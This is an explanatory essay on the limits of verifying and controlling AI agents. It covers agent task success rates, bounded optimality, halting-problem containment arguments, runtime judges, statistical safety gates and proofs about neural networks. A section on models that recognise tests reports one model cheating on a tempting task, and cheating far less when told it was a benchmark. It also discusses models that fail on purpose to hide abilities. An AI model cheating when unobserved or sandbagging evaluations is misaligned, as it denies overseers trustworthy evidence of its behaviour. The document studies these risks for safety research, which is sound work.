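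Agents do less well on ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, nearly half of the research tasks that staff gave them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. The October figures are another test of accumulating errors. If errors came at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the success rate would fall from 46% to about 21%. It fell only to 35%, though staff may have been more careful about which long tasks they delegated.

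Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam used company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 80% threshold is very sensitive to badly specified tasks. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach it. But the gap is large, and other evidence also shows that test scores overstate practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

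AI agents perform much better on some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Models also struggle with judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

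One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check success automatically. A good choice of research question is much harder to reward, because people may not know for months whether it was good. But this weakness may not last. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

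### Bounded optimality

If perfect decisions are out of reach, we need another standard for judging agents. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in 1995, called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine. In symbols, the best program is

ℓ* = argmax V(ℓ, M, E, U), over all programs ℓ that run on machine M,

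where V is the average score, E is a stated set of environments with their probabilities, and U is the measure of success.

Suppose a robot sorts letters that pass by at one per second. One program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it misses every other letter and sorts only 49.5% correctly. A simpler program takes half a second and reads 90% correctly. The simpler program is better on this computer, but on one twice as fast, the first program keeps up and is better. The time an agent spends computing therefore affects its performance, but AIXI's definition ignores that time.

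A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best. Finding it may be extremely hard, for the same reasons that training is hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a looser standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Majumdar's definition of general intelligence includes a resource budget but is looser still, because it requires only a passing score on most tasks.

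Bounded optimality also depends on the choice of environments, much as AIXI depends on its reference machine. But engineers can choose environments that resemble the ones where the agent will work and test it there. An agent that never did anything would then get a low score, unless those environments really punished every action.

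## Do the theorems limit control over an AI more than its ability?

An agent can be useful even if it fails at some tasks, but a single failure can be a disaster if the agent controls something dangerous. Computability theory may therefore be a bigger problem for controlling AI than for building it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do and improves its average performance, with safety research, which has to show what nobody can make a system do and limit the worst outcomes. A model that handles 99.9% of a billion requests correctly is very capable but still fails a million times.

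Undecidability concerns programs that must be right about every input. A safety guarantee must also cover every input, but general intelligence requires success only on most tasks.

### From the halting problem to AI safety

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gave a well-known argument that nobody can guarantee control of an AI far more intelligent than people. In their definition, a control strategy contains an AI if it stops the AI from acting whenever the action would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a program that can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans, and they prove that no such program exists.

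The proof works like that of Rice's theorem. For any program T and input I, the proof constructs a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. T has no contact with the outside world, so the new program does harm only if T halts on I. Harm's output for the new program would therefore show whether T halts on I. Rice's theorem gives the same result for other safety properties of what a program computes.

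This proof rules out a method that judges every program correctly, but a particular AI can still be provably safe. The proof also requires a verdict before the program starts. A guard that watches the program as it runs doesn't need to predict whether T will halt, because it can block the harmful action if the program ever reaches it. This would prevent all the harm in the proof without stopping any harmless program. In practice, recognising harmful actions in time is hard because an email or an order for chemicals can look innocent, but this difficulty doesn't come from the halting problem.

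Alfonseca and colleagues also compared the task to the Busy Beaver problem. When they wrote, researchers had not determined whether about 40 five-state Turing machines ever halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect. Researchers have since settled all the five-state machines. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. It can be easier to prove that a million-line accounting program never deletes a file than to prove that Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, never halts.

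*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still be safe. For example, nobody can predict all the moves of a strong chess program, but a few lines of code can guarantee that every move is legal.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs won't start a nuclear war. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't answer this question.

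### Rice's theorem also applies to ability

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem also covers the property of displaying superintelligence, so no program can always correctly decide which programs are superintelligent. Majumdar makes the same argument about AGI and concludes that no agent can contain a procedure that correctly certifies whether any given agent, including itself, is an AGI. He also concludes that self-improvement plans that rely on such a procedure are ill-posed.

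Majumdar's proof has a gap because his agents work within a fixed budget of time and memory, while the proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that can run another program for as long as it takes. If a program can simulate the tasks and generate them with the right probabilities, a certifier can run the agent on enough of them to estimate its pass rate as accurately as desired. This could take an impractical amount of time, but the certifier would fail to reach a decision only for agents whose pass rate exactly equals a pass mark. An agent that improves itself also needs only good evidence about its next version, not a method that works for all agents.

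Computability theory therefore applies equally to ability and safety, but people can tolerate fewer failures of safety. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on less than 5% of tasks takes 59 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million. People can also use a system without first certifying its ability, because they can check its answer to a task and try something else if the answer is wrong.

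A program that does nothing is provably safe, so the hard part is making a system both safe and useful. Society doesn't demand proof of safety from people, and nobody can prove that a surgeon will never harm a patient. But a surgeon treats one patient at a time, while millions of copies of an AI model can share the same flaw.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem remains even if all computers are finite, and that self-modification reproduces it. A perfect verifier would have three properties:

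- Soundness: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- Completeness: it certifies every safe system.
- Tractability: it gives its answer in a reasonable time.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier for highly expressive systems can have all three. An exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case this takes far too long, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Even unlimited time isn't enough to cover all possible finite systems. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

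Engineers already deal with this limit by giving up completeness. For example, type checkers in many programming languages reject some programs that would run without errors.

Gumbau Mezquita considers self-modifying systems in which a rule turns each version into the next. For some rules, no program can determine for every version whether the next step will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe if and only if this one is". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

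This conclusion doesn't follow. A calculator could rewrite itself every night to handle numbers one digit longer. Its behaviour would keep changing, but it would be easy to prove that it will never print a letter. Similarly, a more powerful system could be designed to install a new version only if a fixed checker, which the system can't alter, accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the checker is sound and the original version is safe, all later versions are safe too. However, the system must reject any improvement whose safety it can't prove, including many harmless ones.

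Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor has to be as powerful as the AI it supervises and would therefore be just as hard to verify. But Lean's small kernel accepted the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof the kernel could never have found. A simple checker can supervise a much more capable system if that system has to provide proofs.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems shows that for any verifier that judges systems only by their behaviour on a finite set of inputs, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This limits testing, but a verifier that reads the program's code can prove facts about infinitely many inputs, much as the Busy Beaver deciders prove that some machines run forever.

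### Designing systems for verification

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can judge the safety of every possible AI system, but point out that designers can choose which system to build. If designers start with components that provably have a safety property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system will have it too.

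They also propose that an AI should always halt within a limited number of steps. A standard neural network does this automatically, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. A language model produces tokens in a loop, so its software has to stop it after some maximum number. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit.

Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its safety decidable. For any program p, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs p for n steps, and prints "harm" if p has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. The second program halts on every input, but it prints "harm" for some n if and only if p halts. So no method can tell, for every p, whether the second program is safe. The proposal by Melo and colleagues avoids this problem by also limiting the length of the input, which leaves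 only finitely many cases to check.

The limits needn't reduce an AI's ability much, since people also read a finite amount and live for a finite time. But any useful system has an enormous number of cases to check. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a feasible number of states to examine, but just ten bytes of memory have that many possible states.

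Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A separate program, the judge, approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. If the judge correctly identifies harmful outputs, the combined system is safe even if the AI inside it is not. The check requires extra computation and loses some answers. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Engineers can write an exact rule to check that an output is a number between 0 and 1, but they can't yet write one to check that it harms nobody.

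A checker can also refuse whatever it can't prove safe. *CARVE* (2026) presents a checker for self-driving cars that tries to repair rule-breaking manoeuvres. It accepted 581 cases and refused 8, so it lost little by being cautious. But its guarantee covers only a finite grid of possible adjustments and a list of declared rules, not whether another driver will make room.

Refusal can rule out far more inputs when those inputs are hostile. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate for how much edits to a text can change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The certificate is always correct when its conditions hold. They held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries designed to cause trouble.

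### Statistical guarantees

If developers cannot get a proof, they may accept a small, measured risk. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers an agent that takes up to H steps, with a gate that allows or blocks each one. If the gate misses at most a fraction δ/H of the violations at each step, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most δ, because the risks across all steps add up to at most δ.

If episodes have 100 steps and the total allowed risk is 1%, the gate may miss only one violation in 10,000. The usual way of setting its threshold then requires at least 9,999 examples of violations, even if the gate catches all of them. *What Can Be Enforced?* also gives a certificate for whole episodes that does not divide the risk by the number of steps.

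This approach requires no theory of how the agent works, but it assumes that the examples and the real cases are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order from the same source. A new kind of attack breaks this assumption. Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a block one may give up while the other tries another violation. Records of unblocked behaviour therefore can't show how many harmless actions the gate will have to block to prevent all violations.

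Statistical guarantees can work well in limited settings. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) studies robots made of modules that split and merge, and tests a method for certifying which arrangements of modules can do a task. The paper reports that 0.95% of 1,050 test episodes included an unsafe decision, below the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. On hard cases, the method certified 95.3% of the decisions that were within the robots' ability, compared with 84.7% for an earlier method.

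A 10% limit would be far too high for an AI that could cause a catastrophe. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that using every available safety measure doesn't by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. The risk must also be limited, justified and open to reassessment.

### The limits of explanation

Developers could try to understand a model instead of testing it. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four things can't all be true: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can understand the explanation of the AI, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. They treat an explanation as completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any desired accuracy. They judge whether people can understand an explanation only by its length, because people can't understand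 one that is too long to read.

The argument turns the explanation into a compressor.

1. Given a question X, use the explanation to calculate the probability that the AI assigns to the correct answer Y.
2. Arithmetic coding can then store Y in about as many bits as the AI's loss on it.
3. The explanation and this code together describe Y to anyone who has X. On average, they can't be shorter than the shortest such description, so

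length of explanation + average loss ≥ average K(Y|X), apart from small terms.

If the answers are complex and the loss is low, the explanation must be long.

This bound is weak for short answers. K(Y|X) is never much larger than the length of Y, so a 1,000-character reply can't require an explanation much longer than 1,000 characters. The bound becomes important when we treat many questions as one long question. A million people's birthdays contain about 8.5 million bits, so if a model knows nearly all of them, a completely faithful explanation of it takes about a megabyte, which is more than anyone could keep in mind.

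This limit comes from incompressibility, not undecidability. It doesn't prevent short explanations of the behaviour that matters for safety. If the last line of the birthday program blocks all output except dates, that line is enough to show that the program never prints a password. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that are important for its use.

### Proofs about real neural networks

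Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and each neuron's output was linear on either side of a threshold. For any given combination of neurons above their thresholds, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. There are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, such combinations, but Katz's team wrote a program, Reluplex, that could rule out most of them without examining each one.

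Researchers proved, for example, that one neural network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input that violated another property they had hoped to prove. Later programs have handled much larger image networks, mostly to prove that small changes to a particular picture can't change the label the network gives it.

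Leading language models are much harder to verify. They have billions of weights or more, and nobody has a formula for most of the properties people care about. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking a system's safety on all inputs is coNP-complete. This means that one harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe system has no such input. Like the hardness results about training, this result is about the worst case, and the success of Reluplex shows that some real networks are easier to check. Yao expects methods like Reluplex to reach fundamental limits as systems become more capable.

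Yao also argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible, because people use machine learning when they can't list all the rules for a task, but teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only a complete list could supply. The same reasoning would rule out teaching a network to recognise cats, since nobody can list all the rules for that either, yet networks learn to do it by generalising from incomplete examples. It is still unclear whether they generalise reliably enough to be safe in rare and dangerous cases.

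### Models that recognise tests

Since proofs don't cover leading models, developers rely heavily on tests and monitoring. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. AISI tests models before their release, and it says those tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

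A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

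Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was measuring had a large effect, while telling it only that it was in a test had no significant effect. A false description of what was measured shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the added sentence also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

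If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the test cases and the real cases are no longer exchangeable, and even millions of successful trials may tell us little about real use. This weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of ability. A model could hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't fake a correct proof, so one that proves a new theorem in a test can prove theorems, whether or not it suspects a test. Good behaviour is easier to fake, because a model that would cheat elsewhere can choose not to cheat in the test.

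Such a model resembles the systems in Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about finite sets of inputs, but the theorem shows only that these systems exist, not why training would produce one. The immediate cause of the behavior is that models have become better at noticing clues that they are being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare how models behave in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track this difference.

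### Would a solution to the halting problem help?

To test whether undecidability causes these difficulties, suppose we had a device that solved the halting problem. To find out whether any prompt could make a model print a particular dangerous recipe, we could write a program that tries every prompt and halts if one works, then use the device to check whether the program halts. This would be extremely useful, but we would still have to define harm precisely and predict what the model's outputs would cause people and machines to do.

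For real models, a less powerful device would do almost as well. Their prompts have a maximum length, so a fast method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check could find a prompt that produces the recipe or show that none exists. The practical obstacle to this check is therefore computing time.

Computing time also limits the search for capable programs, but shortcuts help more with that search than with ruling out harmful prompts. Developers can use a good program even if the unreliable method that found it would have failed on other problems, but when an equally unreliable method finds no harmful prompt, there may still be one.
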